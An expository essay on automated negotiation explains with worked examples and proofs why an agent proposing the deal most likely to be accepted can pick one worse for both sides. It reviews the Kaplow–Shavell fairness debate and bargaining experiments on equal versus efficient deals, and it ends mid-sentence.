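# Why maximizing predicted acceptance need not produce Pareto-efficient proposals

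## What is an agent doing when it proposes the deal most likely to be accepted?

An acceptance-maximizing agent is a computer program that proposes to two people the deal they are both most likely to accept. It belongs to automated negotiation, the branch of computer science that studies programs that bargain for people or mediate between them. Either person can refuse a deal, but people may accept one partly because it looks familiar or even-handed, whatever it is worth to them. The agent may therefore pass over a deal that would have left both of them better off.

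Two people have several issues to settle, and the agent proposes a package, meaning a deal that settles all of them. Each person accepts or rejects the package as a whole, and it takes effect only if both accept. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) simulated a similar arrangement in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*. Their mediator proposed contracts of 100 clauses, each either included or left out, and two software agents voted on every contract. If both voted yes, the mediator changed one clause at random and called another vote. If not, it went back to the last contract both had accepted and changed a clause of that one.

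More recently, language models have mediated disputes between real people. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators suggested trade-offs in buyer-seller disputes much more often than human mediators did, with an average of 0.38 versus 0.07 on the study's measure.

### What a package is worth to each side

A deal's utility is how much it is worth to one side, counted here in points. In *PieArena* (2026), a test of language models as negotiators, each party has a private utility for every possible agreement and a fallback payoff, which it gets if there is no agreement. A party's surplus is its utility from an agreement minus its fallback payoff, so it does better by agreeing than by walking away only when its surplus is above zero.

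Take an example constructed for illustration. Research groups A and B share a microscope and a technician, and each month they have 10 microscope days and 10 technician days to divide. (Treat each group as one person, say the head of the laboratory.) Group A values a microscope day at 7 points and a technician day at 3. Group B values them the other way round, at 3 and 7. If they fail to agree, nobody gets any days and both score 0. Write m for the microscope days that go to A and t for the technician days that go to A, with the rest going to B. Then:

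A's points = 7m + 3t

B's points = 3(10 − m) + 7(10 − t)

An even split divides each resource equally, regardless of how much each side values it. Here it gives each group 5 microscope days and 5 technician days, so A gets 35 + 15 = 50 points and B gets 15 + 35 = 50. In the full trade, A takes every microscope day and B takes every technician day, so each group gets 10 × 7 = 70 points.

A package is Pareto-dominated when another available package is better for at least one side and worse for neither. The full trade dominates the even split because each group gains 20 points. Each side concedes what it values less in return for what it values more, which negotiation researchers call integrative bargaining.

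Starting from the even split, A gives B one technician day in exchange for one microscope day. Each loses 3 points and gains 7, for a net gain of 4. Five such swaps complete the full trade. The same swap is possible from any package in which A still has a technician day and B still has a microscope day, so every such package is dominated.

The remaining packages, which no available package dominates, are Pareto-efficient and make up the efficient frontier. If the groups divide only whole days, there are 11 × 11 = 121 packages, of which 21 are efficient. In 11 of these, A has all the microscope days and anywhere from zero to ten technician days. In the other 10, B has all the technician days and at least one microscope day. On a plot with A's points on one axis and B's on the other, the frontier runs in a straight line from 100/0, where A takes everything, to a corner at 70/70, and then in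 another straight line to 0/100. On the first stretch, A loses 3 points and B gains 7 for each technician day that passes from A to B. On the second, A loses 7 points and B gains 3 for each microscope day that passes from A to B.

| Package | A's points | B's points | Joint value | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trade | 70 | 70 | 140 | Yes |
| A takes all microscope days and 2 technician days | 76 | 56 | 132 | Yes |
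| Even split | 50 | 50 | 100 | No |
| A takes everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| Reverse of the full trade | 30 | 30 | 60 | No |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Joint value is the sum of both sides' points, and it differs from efficiency, as the table shows. "A takes everything" is efficient because any change that helps B hurts A, yet its joint value is no higher than the even split's, and group B has no reason to sign it. It also doesn't dominate the even split, since B would lose 50 points. Only five efficient whole-day packages dominate the even split, with scores of 76/56, 73/63, 70/70, 63/73 and 56/76.

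Joint value also adds one person's points to another's, unlike dominance, so it relies on the strong assumption that both people's points are on the same scale. Tripling all of B's points would move the largest sum from the full trade (70 + 210 = 280) to giving B everything (0 + 300 = 300). Dominance would not change, because it compares each person's points only with that same person's points under another package. We can therefore say that the full trade beats the even split without deciding whose points count for more.

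### How the agent arrives at a proposal

The agent may have none of these point values. It has an acceptance model, which predicts the probability that a person accepts a given package. The input is a description of the package, often with facts about the person or the bargaining so far. To build such a model, a developer collects packages that people have been offered, labels each one "accept" or "reject" according to the answer, and fits the model to these records.

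Logistic regression is a common way to do the fitting. It gives each feature of the package a weight, adds up the weighted features to a score s, and turns the score into a probability:

probability of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The fitting procedure adjusts the weights until accepted packages in the records tend to get high probabilities and rejected ones low probabilities. For group A, the features might be the number of microscope days, the number of technician days, and whether the days divide equally. The procedure doesn't need to be given the fact that a microscope day is worth 7 points to A. A's past answers will partly reflect that value, along with whatever else led A to accept.

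With a model for each person in hand, the agent works in four steps:

1. It generates candidate packages. With 121 of them it can take them all; with the 100-clause contracts of Klein and colleagues, of which there are about 10^30, it could only ever look at a sample.
2. It runs each candidate through both models and gets two probabilities.
3. It combines the two into the probability that both people accept.
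4. It proposes the candidate with the highest result.

If the two answers are independent, the third step is to multiply the two acceptance probabilities. Independence means that, for a given package, learning A's answer would not change the estimate of B's. This is plausible when both answer privately and at the same time. If each accepts with probability 0.8, both accept with probability 0.64. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

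Recommender systems for hiring use the same product. *A Best-of-Both Approach to Improve Match Predictions and Reciprocal Recommendations* (2024) multiplies the probability that a company approaches a job seeker by the probability that the job seeker responds, and treats the result as the probability of a match. Because the job seeker is responding to the company's approach, the second probability is best read as the chance of a response given that approach. On that reading, the product is correct whether or not the two decisions are independent. An agent that shows B a package only after A has agreed to it could use the product in the same way, provided that its model of B is based on cases in which B knew the other side had agreed.

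### Why choose acceptance as the target

An agent predicts acceptance for the practical reason that a log records whether a person said yes or no, but not how much the deal was worth to them. That value stays private, and the person may never have worked it out. The agent in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) has its own utility function but not the other side's, so it uses an acceptance probability for each bid instead. An agent can also estimate the hidden values directly, with some error. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), a language-model system that inferred people's preferences before a mediation had a root-mean-square error (a measure of the typical miss) of 0.61, against 0.95 for human mediators. The system was clearly more accurate than the humans in the one scenario tested, but its estimates were still some way from people's actual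 preferences.

Acceptance is easy to observe, but even an honest, well-informed yes or no gives little information about how much a deal is worth. Klein and colleagues found this with a mediator that sometimes pursued rejected contracts to look for better ones beyond them. When the two voters could only accept or reject, the final joint value was well below what the researchers had reached by other means. When each voter could also mark a vote as strong or weak, it rose to about 99% of the optimum. The improvement came from one extra bit per vote, which let the mediator follow up a change that one side wanted badly and the other minded only a little. The voters were simulated and judged contracts by their utility alone, so familiarity and apparent fairness can't explain the shortfall.

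A second reason is that a rejected deal helps nobody. Even a very good full trade leaves both groups at 0 if it is refused, and a proposer who ignores the chance of refusal will waste proposals on packages that never take effect. This justifies giving acceptance some weight, but it does not by itself justify considering only acceptance, because the expected gain from a proposal also depends on how much the deal would bring if accepted.

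Many people would also want to protect consent, even if an agent could read everyone's utility perfectly. People are entitled to refuse a deal that an outsider thinks is good for them. Some current systems ask for consent as a separate step. In a negotiation logged in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent provisionally agreed to hand over 43 dollars and keep 57, but its user had to approve that exact deal before it became binding. The user approved. The recorded reasoning was that 57 dollars was better than getting nothing without a deal, and that the user had already authorized the concession.

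That is a good reason to consent, but it compares the deal only with the fallback. Group A could approve the even split for the same reason, since 50 points are much better than 0. Two such approvals establish that the package is better than no agreement, but not whether a better package was available, which neither person had to check.

### How this differs from maximizing payoff or joint value

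Most bargaining programs that estimate the probability of acceptance do so to benefit one side. The review *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) describes this technique as popular because it lets an agent search for the bid it most prefers among those the opponent would still accept. The agent's goal is to maximize its own payoff, and the probability of acceptance serves as a constraint or a weight.

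In a restaurant example from Florijn and colleagues, Bo has time to suggest one place for dinner to a friend, Ace. Bo's utility is 0.5 for Italian, 0.9 for sushi and 0.3 for fast food, and Ace would accept these with probability 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying utility by probability gives 0.20, 0.18 and 0.27, so Bo should suggest fast food. Now suppose Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, to eat if Ace refuses. The expected values become 0.32, 0.34 and 0.29. Sushi is now the best suggestion because Bo loses less if Ace refuses. An acceptance-maximizing agent placed between the two friends would suggest fast food both times, regardless of how much Bo prefers sushi. Ace is most likely to accept it, and Bo would accept it too if willing to take anything better than the fallback.

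A bargaining agent in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) follows Bo's logic with fitted models. A logistic model estimates the chance that the opponent accepts, a second model estimates the payoff after a rejection, and the agent picks the offer with the highest expected value. The design includes a safeguard: the program may use the fitted acceptance model only if predicted acceptance falls as the share demanded rises. (In the version described, the data for the two models did not overlap, so the program still made its offers by a fixed rule.)

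Maximizing joint value is another aim, and the closest to what people usually want from a mediator. *PieArena* measures a deal's efficiency as its total surplus divided by the largest total the scenario allows, a narrower meaning than Pareto efficiency. On that scale, the full trade scores 100% and the even split scores 100/140, or about 71%. A high acceptance rate is no substitute for this score. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) compared several bargaining programs and found that how often negotiations ended on a program's own offer was not strongly related to how well the program did. This is weak evidence, because a program could also do well by accepting others' offers.

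Any package that maximizes joint value must be Pareto-efficient, because a package that dominated it would have a higher sum. Maximizing acceptance carries the same guarantee in one setting. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) studies dating and job platforms, where both sides must accept a match, and proves that recommendations which maximize the expected number of matches are Pareto-efficient. But its model defines a user's utility as their expected number of matches, so maximizing mutual acceptance also maximizes the sum of what users value. Groups A and B instead value microscope and technician days, so an agent that maximizes the product of their acceptance probabilities has no such guarantee, unless those probabilities follow the points closely enough to rank the full trade above the even split.

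## How can the deal most likely to be accepted be worse for both sides?

Suppose the heads of groups A and B look at two things when the agent shows them a package: how many points it brings their own group, and how evenly it divides the days. Anyone can see the second at a glance, without knowing what a day is worth to whom. Call it visible evenness, and measure it as

e = 1 − (|m − 5| + |t − 5|) / 10

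where m and t are, as before, the microscope days and technician days that go to A, and the bars mean the size of a difference regardless of its sign. The even split has e = 1, and every day that moves away from it takes off 0.1. The full trade moves five days of each kind, so it has e = 0. "A takes everything" also has e = 0, even though the full trade gives the groups equal points and "A takes everything" gives B none. The formula counts days and ignores what they are worth.

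Now give each group the same acceptance model, a logistic regression with the score

z = −2 + 0.04 × points + 2e

which the logistic formula turns into a probability of acceptance. The weights are invented for illustration, and how much real people care about evenness is a matter for experiments. Assume also that the two groups answer independently, so the agent multiplies their probabilities. The table follows the swaps that lead from the even split to the full trade, with A giving up one technician day for one microscope day each time.

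| Swaps made | Points for each group | Evenness e | Score z | Each accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even split) | 50 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| 1 | 54 | 0.8 | 1.76 | 85.3% | 72.8% |
| 2 | 58 | 0.6 | 1.52 | 82.1% | 67.3% |
| 3 | 62 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 78.2% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 66 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 73.9% | 54.6% |
| 5 (full trade) | 70 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 69.0% | 47.6% |

Each swap makes both groups 4 points better off but less likely to say yes. The 4 points add 0.16 to z, but the swap also lowers evenness by 0.2, which subtracts 0.4 from z. The agent therefore proposes the even split, even though both groups would be better off with the full trade.

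None of the other 115 packages does better. Moving one day away from the even split raises the average of the two groups' points by at most 2, which adds 0.08 to the average z score, but the loss of evenness subtracts 0.2. So the average z score is highest at the even split. The two z scores are also equal there, and for a given average, the product of two logistic probabilities is largest when the scores are equal.

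If the weight on evenness is c instead of 2, the even split has z = c and the full trade still has z = 0.8, so the trade wins only if c is below 0.8. (At exactly 0.8, all six packages in the table tie.) Dividing c by 0.04 converts it into points. A weight of 0.8 makes perfect evenness worth 20 points, which is what each group gains from the full trade. A weight of 2 makes it worth 50 points, so a package as uneven as the full trade would have to give a group all 100 available points for that group to find it as acceptable as the even split.

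The agent is right that the even split is more likely to be accepted. If it can propose only once, the even split also gives each group more points on average, about 39 compared with 33 for the other deal, because a refusal leaves both with 0. But if both groups sign the even split, each gets 50 points when the other deal would have given each of them 70.

### When maximizing acceptance is safe

If c is 0, the trouble disappears. The even split then has z = 0, so each group accepts with probability 50% and both accept with probability 25%. The full trade keeps its 47.6%, and the agent proposes it. This is a case of a general result:

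*If the joint score of a package depends only on the two sides' utilities, and strictly rises whenever one side's utility rises and the other's stays the same, then every package with the highest score is Pareto-efficient.*

To prove it, write the joint score as F(a, b), where a and b are the two utilities. Let x be a package with the highest score, worth a to one side and b to the other. Suppose some available package y dominated x. Then y would be worth a′ and b′, with a′ at least as large as a, b′ at least as large as b, and at least one of them strictly larger. Now change the utilities one at a time, from (a, b) to (a′, b) and then to (a′, b′). Neither step can lower F, and at least one of them raises it, so F(a′, b′) is greater than F(a, b). But then y would have a higher score than x, which contradicts the choice of x. So no such y exists. (The halfway point (a′, b) need not belong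 to any real package, because F is defined for pairs of numbers.)

The product of two acceptance probabilities meets the condition if each person's probability strictly rises with that person's own points and is never zero. If B were certain to refuse, raising A's points would leave the product at zero. Logistic probabilities never reach zero, so they qualify. Tomita and Yokoyama proved a guarantee for matching platforms that fits the same pattern, because their score was the sum of what users valued, and a sum rises with each of its parts.

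The result holds even if the predicted probabilities are far too high or far too low, provided that they rank the packages correctly. The two sides' points need not be on the same scale either. But the result does not guarantee any particular division of the gains. An agent that gave A's points more weight could propose the package worth 76 to A and 56 to B, which is also efficient.

A score that depends only on the two sides' utilities can still favor an inefficient deal if it doesn't rise with each side's utility. Suppose the score is joint value minus twice the gap between the two sides' points. An even split of 50 points each scores 100 − 0 = 100. The efficient package, worth 56 to A and 76 to B, scores 132 − 40 = 92, although both sides prefer it. An agent choosing between the two by this score would propose the even split, which is worse for both.

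### What breaks the guarantee

Any feature that raises acceptance without raising value can have the same effect as evenness. Suppose evenness has no weight, but the groups like last year's arrangement, so repeating it adds w to z. Suppose that arrangement was the reverse of the full trade, with A taking every technician day and B every microscope day. It is worth 30 points to each group, so its score is −2 + 1.2 + w = w − 0.8. If w is above 1.6, this score beats the full trade's 0.8, and the agent proposes repeating last year's arrangement even though it is worth less than half as much to each group as the full trade.

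People accept or reject a deal according to what they think it is worth, which can differ from what it is really worth. Suppose A's head believes that a microscope day is worth 4 points and a technician day 6, when they are really worth 7 and 3, and B's head makes the mirror-image mistake. Each then values the full trade at 40 points, the even split at 50 and the reverse of the full trade at 60. If acceptance depends only on these perceived points and rises with them, the agent proposes the reverse of the full trade, which is really worth 30 points to each group. This can happen even if the agent predicts their answers perfectly. A milder mistake would do no harm if it left the full trade looking best, as it would if A's head put the days at 6 and 4, and B's head at 4 and 6. Errors in the acceptance model likewise affect the choice only when they change which package ranks first.

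The agent can leave out a harmless improvement because one side dislikes the other's gain. Suppose the department can add a training course for A's staff to the even split. The course is worth 10 points to A and doesn't change B's points, so the groups would go from 50/50 to 60/50. A's acceptance depends on its own points, with z = −2 + 0.04 × points, so its probability of accepting rises from 50% to 59.9%. B's acceptance depends on its lead over A, with z = 0.04 × (B's points − A's points), so its probability falls from 50% to 40.1%. The chance that both accept falls from 25.0% to 24.0%, so the agent leaves the course out. Measured in points, the proposal with the course dominates the one without it, but this no longer holds if B's resentment counts as a real loss to B.

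**An incomplete candidate list.** The proof compares the winner only with packages the agent has scored. If the agent draws 20 of the 121 packages at random, it misses the full trade about five times in six. About 40% of the time, it misses all five of the efficient packages that beat the even split for both groups. It may then settle on a package such as 66/66, the best on its list but still worse for both groups than the full trade. A better acceptance model can't fix this, because the model never scores the missing packages.

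A dominated package can have the same predicted acceptance as an efficient one. Suppose each group accepts any package that gives it more than 45 points and refuses everything else. Both groups then accept either the even split or the full trade with certainty, so the agent has no reason to choose one over the other. Of the 121 packages, 25 give both groups more than 45 points, and 18 of those are dominated. An agent that picked at random among the 25 would propose a dominated package 72% of the time.

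When several packages tie for the highest score, an agent may propose a bad one, but it doesn't have to. As long as a higher utility never lowers the score, at least one of the tied packages is efficient, because any package that dominates a top-scoring package must also tie for the top. An agent that knew the points could break the tie in favor of the better deal. If it instead favors evenness, however slightly, it will pick the even split every time.

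A milder kind of flatness arises when the two groups' answers are closely linked. If the group less likely to accept says yes only when the other would too, the chance that both accept is the lower of the two probabilities. Packages worth 60/60 and 60/75 then tie, since B's extra 15 points don't affect the lower probability. Ordinary logistic models can also produce near-flatness. When both packages have predicted probabilities around 99%, the difference between them may be smaller than the model's error, in which case chance decides which ranks higher.

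### Is the problem just a bad formula?

A theorem from welfare economics suggests that the even split can win under other weights and other measures of evenness too. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved that any non-welfarist method of judging public policies will, in some situation, rank one state of the world above another that every person prefers. A non-welfarist method judges policies partly by something other than their effects on people's utilities, such as whether a punishment fits the crime.

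Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, give the proof in words, using the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims. They compare two legal regimes in which everyone is equally well off. In Fair, wrongdoers pay compensation. In Unfair, they pay higher fines instead, and social insurance looks after the victims. If the principle has any weight of its own, Fair must rank above Unfair. Suppose Unfair then becomes slightly cheaper to run, and everyone receives an equal share of the saving, perhaps a penny each. The principle surely matters more than a penny, so Fair still ranks above Unfair, even though everyone is now better off under Unfair.

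Their subject was public policy. The adaptation to acceptance scores that follows is made here and is not theirs. It needs some good that both sides want, that can come in very small amounts, and that can be added to a package without changing anything else about it. Money is the obvious one. The argument then runs:

1. Take two packages, x and y, that give A the same utility and give B the same utility, but suppose x has the higher acceptance score. Such a pair exists somewhere if the score depends on anything besides utilities.
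2. Add a small amount of money for each side to y. Both sides now prefer the enlarged y to the original y, and therefore also to x.
3. If the amount is small enough, the score of y rises by less than the gap between x and y. So x still has the higher score.
4. An agent choosing between x and the enlarged y proposes x, and both sides would rather have had the other.

Step 3 relies on the acceptance score being continuous. If the rest of the package stays fixed and the added amount of a good shrinks toward zero, the score of the enlarged package must approach the score of the original. The score needs to be continuous in only one such good.

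No two of the 121 packages in the microscope example give the groups the same pair of point totals, so to apply the argument, suppose the department can also add money for laboratory supplies, with every 100 dollars worth one point to the group that gets it. An even split with 2,000 dollars for each group and the full trade with no money are then both worth 70/70. With the original weight of 2 on evenness, the even split scores z = 2.8 and has an 88.9% chance of being accepted by both groups, while the full trade scores z = 0.8 and has a 47.6% chance. Adding 100 dollars per group to the full trade makes it worth 71/71, which is better for both groups than the even split, but raises its chance of mutual acceptance only to 48.8%, still far below 88.9%.

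Even if the department added 4,900 dollars per group to the full trade instead of 100, making it worth 119 points to each, the agent would still propose the version worth 70. The scores would be equal only at 5,000 dollars, because that is what perfect evenness is worth under this model.

### The dispute over continuity

Kaplow and Shavell's theorem drew objections, mostly from Howard Chang, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), Chang accepted that the proof was valid but saw no reason why a ranking should be continuous. He built rankings that use information about fairness but never place a state below one that is worse for everyone. He started with an ordinary fairness ranking and, wherever it put a state below one that was worse for everyone, moved the better state up just far enough to rank above the other. Under such a ranking,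 the cheaper version of Unfair jumps past Fair as soon as everyone gains the penny.

One of Chang's procedures, applied to the microscope example with visible evenness as the test of fairness, starts at the even split, which is the fairest package by that test. It then moves to the most even of the packages that are better for both groups, which is worth 54/54. The next step, chosen the same way, is worth 58/58, and the procedure continues until it reaches the full trade, where no further improvement for both is possible. Evenness sets the starting point and guides each step, but the procedure doesn't stop while another package is better for both groups. Each group also gets at least the 50 points it would have had from the even split.

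In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell argue that such a jump leaves fairness with almost no weight. As they explain it, continuity only requires that some amount of unfairness matter more than some saving, however small. Someone who rejects it has to say that saving a billionth of a cent per person outweighs any amount of unfairness. A person who would trade the two at a trillion to one still has a continuous ranking, so the proof applies. Kaplow and Shavell add that a few isolated jumps wouldn't escape the theorem, because the ranking would have to jump at every point where fairness makes a difference.

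Chang had an answer. In his rejoinder, Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, pointed out that the tiny saving wins only when everybody gains from it. In that case, everyone would agree to give up their claim to the fairer outcome. If even one person objected, fairness would still prevail over any gain in total welfare. He also noted that without continuity, fairness can serve as a tiebreaker: rank states by utilities first, and use fairness only where the utilities leave a tie. No one loses by that. (It is the opposite of breaking ties in a flat acceptance score by evenness, because there the tied packages can differ a great deal in what they are worth.)

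Chang's ethical position seems only partly reasonable to me. A claim to fairness that people can waive is still a claim, but the theory then needs some way of finding out what they would waive. The dispute is simpler for an acceptance-maximizing agent, because anyone can check from the formula whether its score is continuous. Logistic regression on amounts of money is continuous, so Chang can't escape the argument by denying continuity. Some other models do have scores that jump. A decision tree, for example, sorts packages by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether a group receives more than 1,000 dollars, and gives every package in the same final category the same probability. But its score changes only at those cutoffs. Between them, adding a few cents doesn't change the score, so the four-step argument still holds.

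Chang's procedure also requires the agent to compare each group's utility from one package with its utility from another, so that it can move a package up the list when both groups would prefer it. The agent may not be able to do this, because an acceptance score doesn't provide that comparison. If the agent only shows the groups the even split and records that both accept, it also gives them no chance to waive evenness.

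Kaplow and Shavell have a shorter argument that doesn't use continuity. It covers symmetric cases, where everyone is in the same position. If a fairness principle leads to a rule with lower overall well-being in such a case, everyone is worse off by the same amount. The two research groups are mirror images of each other rather than identical, and some packages favor one of them. But the same reasoning applies to packages that give both groups equal points, because a lower joint value means fewer points for each. Moving from 140 joint points to 100 therefore leaves each group with 20 fewer. Chang replied that people in a perfectly symmetric world could unanimously waive the fairer rule, and that the real world is rarely like that.

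### Does the theorem cover every scoring rule?

Another objection was that the title of the 2001 article overstated its result. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment published under the same title, accepted the result for a single society in which each person has one fixed utility function. But they argued that "welfarism" in social choice theory usually means something stronger, namely that the same ranking of utilities applies whatever utility functions people have. Extending the theorem to rule out different rankings for different societies takes further assumptions, including transitivity (if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z) and independence, which roughly means that other alternatives can't affect how two states compare.

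Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied, again under that title, "we agree, but it is irrelevant" to what they had set out to show. The theorem needed only that the fairness principles they were criticizing use information other than utilities within a single society, and those principles already do. For example, someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime isn't indifferent between two regimes with identical utilities if punishments fit the crime in only one of them.

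Both sides are right about their own question, but the narrower theorem is the relevant one for the agent because A and B have fixed utilities within one negotiation. The agent doesn't have to treat every pair of negotiators alike for the theorem to apply. For example, it could give extra weight to the points of the more senior laboratory, and change that weight from one pair to the next according to who is senior. Seniority isn't a utility, but within each negotiation the score would still depend only on the two sides' points and rise with each of them, so by the result proved earlier, every proposal would be efficient among the packages the agent had scored. Proposals can be inefficient when the score also depends on a feature that differs between packages in the same negotiation, as evenness does.

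The theorem also does not establish how often this conflict occurs. It guarantees a conflict among some conceivable packages, but the packages available in a given negotiation may not produce one. For instance, an agent that gives evenness a weight of 0.5 proposes the full trade in the original example, because 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.8, and neither group has reason to object.

Now suppose the department rewards sharing by offering each group 2,000 dollars for supplies if they split the days evenly and 500 dollars if they divide them any other way. The even split becomes worth 70/70 and the full trade 75/75. The acceptance scores are z = 1.3 for the even split and z = 1.0 for the full trade, so the same agent, with the same model, now proposes the even split, which is worse for both. The bonus has narrowed the advantage of the full trade from 20 points each to 5, while evenness still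 raises the acceptance score as much as 12.5 points would. For any positive weight on evenness, some offer from the department would have this effect.

How much the two sides can lose depends on how much weight the agent's acceptance model puts on evenness. If the weight is small, the agent will propose the worse deal only when the better one is better by a small margin, so the loss will be small. If the weight is large, the agent can pass over large gains for both sides, as it did with a weight of 2. Which case is closer to real negotiations depends on how many points people would give up for a deal that looks even.

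## Do people choose an even split when they can see a deal that is better for both?

People rarely choose an equal deal when they can see another that pays both of them more. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) had 112 people at the University of East Anglia bargain in pairs over two or three deals, each of which gave each person a set number of points. A pair had 120 seconds to agree. They could chat and change their proposals as often as they liked, and a deal became binding once both had clicked on it. If time ran out, both got nothing. Everyone played 22 games, with partners reshuffled in between, and the experimenters paid out three random games at 20 points to the pound.

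One game offered a choice between 50/50 and 60/120. Of 56 pairs, 52 agreed on 60/120, 3 agreed on 50/50 and 1 reached no agreement. Another game offered 50/50 or 60/70, so the person with the smaller share gained only 10 points by leaving the equal deal, worth 50 pence if that game paid out. Still, 54 of 55 pairs left it. These choices are far from the predictions of the invented acceptance model, which gives evenness a weight of 2.

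The table gives the share of pairs that settled on the equal deal in each of the 22 games. Each row covers two games, one with a single unequal deal and one that also included its mirror image (for example, 120/60 as well as 60/120).

| Equal deal | Unequal deal | Equal deal dominated? | Chose equal, one unequal deal | Chose equal, two unequal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/70 | Yes | 1.8% | 3.6% |
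| 50/50 | 60/120 | Yes | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 50/50 | 60/240 | Yes | 0% | 8.9% |
| 40/40 | 40/120 | Yes | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 30/30 | 40/120 | Yes | 0% | 7.1% |
| 50/50 | 40/70 | No | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| 50/50 | 40/120 | No | 32.1% | 46.4% |
| 50/50 | 40/240 | No | 30.4% | 36.4% |
| 60/60 | 40/120 | No | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| 70/70 | 40/120 | No | 91.1% | 83.0% |
| 80/80 | 40/120 | No | 92.9% | 94.5% |

In the ten games with a Pareto-dominated equal deal, 22 of 557 pairs (about 4%) settled on it. Dominance here is measured in money, so a person who dislikes inequality enough might not see 60/120 as an improvement. The participants had a stronger reason to hold on to equality than groups A and B would have, because every better deal in this experiment put one person ahead of the other, while the full trade gives both groups 70 points.

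The game with 40/40 and 40/120 is an especially hard test because the person who gets 40 either way gains nothing from the unequal deal. In the version with no mirror image, 52 of 56 pairs still chose the unequal deal. Resentment of the kind group B felt over the training course was either uncommon among these subjects or too weak to stop them.

### When equality costs one person something

Pairs chose an equal deal much more often when the alternative would leave one person worse off. Only 1.8% chose 50/50 over 60/70, but 60.7% chose it over 40/70. The two alternatives differ only in whether the person with the smaller share gets 60 or 40, and 50/50 is efficient when that person would get 40.

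Even then, many pairs gave up equality when one person stood to gain a lot. Galeotti and colleagues use a gain-sacrifice ratio, which is what one person gains from leaving the equal deal divided by what the other loses. Moving from 50/50 to 40/70 gives one person 20 more points and the other 10 fewer, so the ratio is 2. For 40/120 it is 7, and for 40/240 it is 19. The share choosing 50/50 was 60.7% at a ratio of 2, 32.1% at 7 and 30.4% at 19. The sacrifice was 10 points each time while the inequality grew, so if dislike of inequality had been the main motive, the equal deal should have become more popular.

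Standard bargaining theories do not predict such a gradual change. If the fallback is zero and people care only about their own points, the Nash bargaining solution picks the deal with the highest product of the two payoffs. A 40/120 deal has a product of 4,800, which is less than the 4,900 of 70/70 but more than the 3,600 of 60/60. The theory therefore predicts that every pair will choose the equal deal at 70/70 and none will at 60/60. In the three-deal games, 83.0% of pairs chose the equal deal at 70/70 and 78.6% chose it at 60/60. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which limits how far either person falls short of the best they could have had, predicts the equal deal in both cases, but also at 50/50, where fewer than half of the pairs chose it. Galeotti and colleagues think the pattern could be explained by a mixture of people who are selfish, averse to inequality or keen to raise the total.

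An acceptance model can realistically give equality a positive weight, because equality does influence which efficient deal people choose. But a modeler can't assume that the same weight applies when both people can see that they would gain by giving up equality.

### The compromise effect

The other deals on the list can also make an equal deal more attractive. When pairs chose between 50/50 and 40/120, 32.1% took 50/50, compared with 46.4% when the list also included 120/40. With all three deals available, 50/50 lies between two that each favor a different person, so it can serve as a compromise.

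Galeotti and colleagues found this compromise effect in 8 of the 11 comparisons. On average, 39.6% of pairs chose the equal deal when there were two unequal ones, against 35.0% when there was one. The evidence is limited, because the average difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05) and only two of the comparisons were significant on their own. People in the same session were not independent of one another, so the tests were based on sessions, and there were only seven.

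The effect conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle John Nash used in his theory of bargaining. Under this principle, a pair who would choose 50/50 from a list of three deals should still choose it after one of the other two is removed. An acceptance model whose only input is the proposed package makes a similar assumption, because it gives 50/50 the same probability of acceptance whatever else was on offer. These results suggest that the assumption is wrong.

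The compromise effect can even lead people to choose a dominated deal. Nobody chose 50/50 over 60/240, but when 240/60 was also available, 5 of 56 pairs chose 50/50. Both people would have done better with either unequal deal, but one of them would have had to let the other take the 240. Another 8 pairs never agreed and got nothing, so stalemate was more common than settling for the equal deal. Many pairs facing two mirror-image deals avoided both outcomes by playing rock-paper-scissors over chat, and they almost always respected the result.

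### Can an obvious-looking deal beat a better one?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate on whatever stands out. When he asked people where they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange a place, Grand Central Station was a popular answer. Such an outcome is called a focal point, and each person chooses it because they expect the other to. Equality can make a deal focal, and so can a high total payoff. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* calls these focal points "payoff-based" to distinguish them from ones that rest on other cues.

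Schelling thought that cues unrelated to payoffs would matter even when people could talk. If bargaining has a deadline, each side must act at the last moment without hearing from the other. If both know which outcome would stand out then, neither has a reason to accept less than that outcome would give them beforehand.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested this idea with a bargaining table on a computer screen. Each player had a base on the table, and discs worth a few pounds each lay between and around the bases. The two players had 90 seconds to claim discs, could see each other's claims, and could leave discs unclaimed. A disc's position had no effect on its value, but a disc close to a player's base might look as if it belonged to that player. One group of 144 people played 18 games, and another group of 168 also played 18, six of which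 were the same as the first group's.

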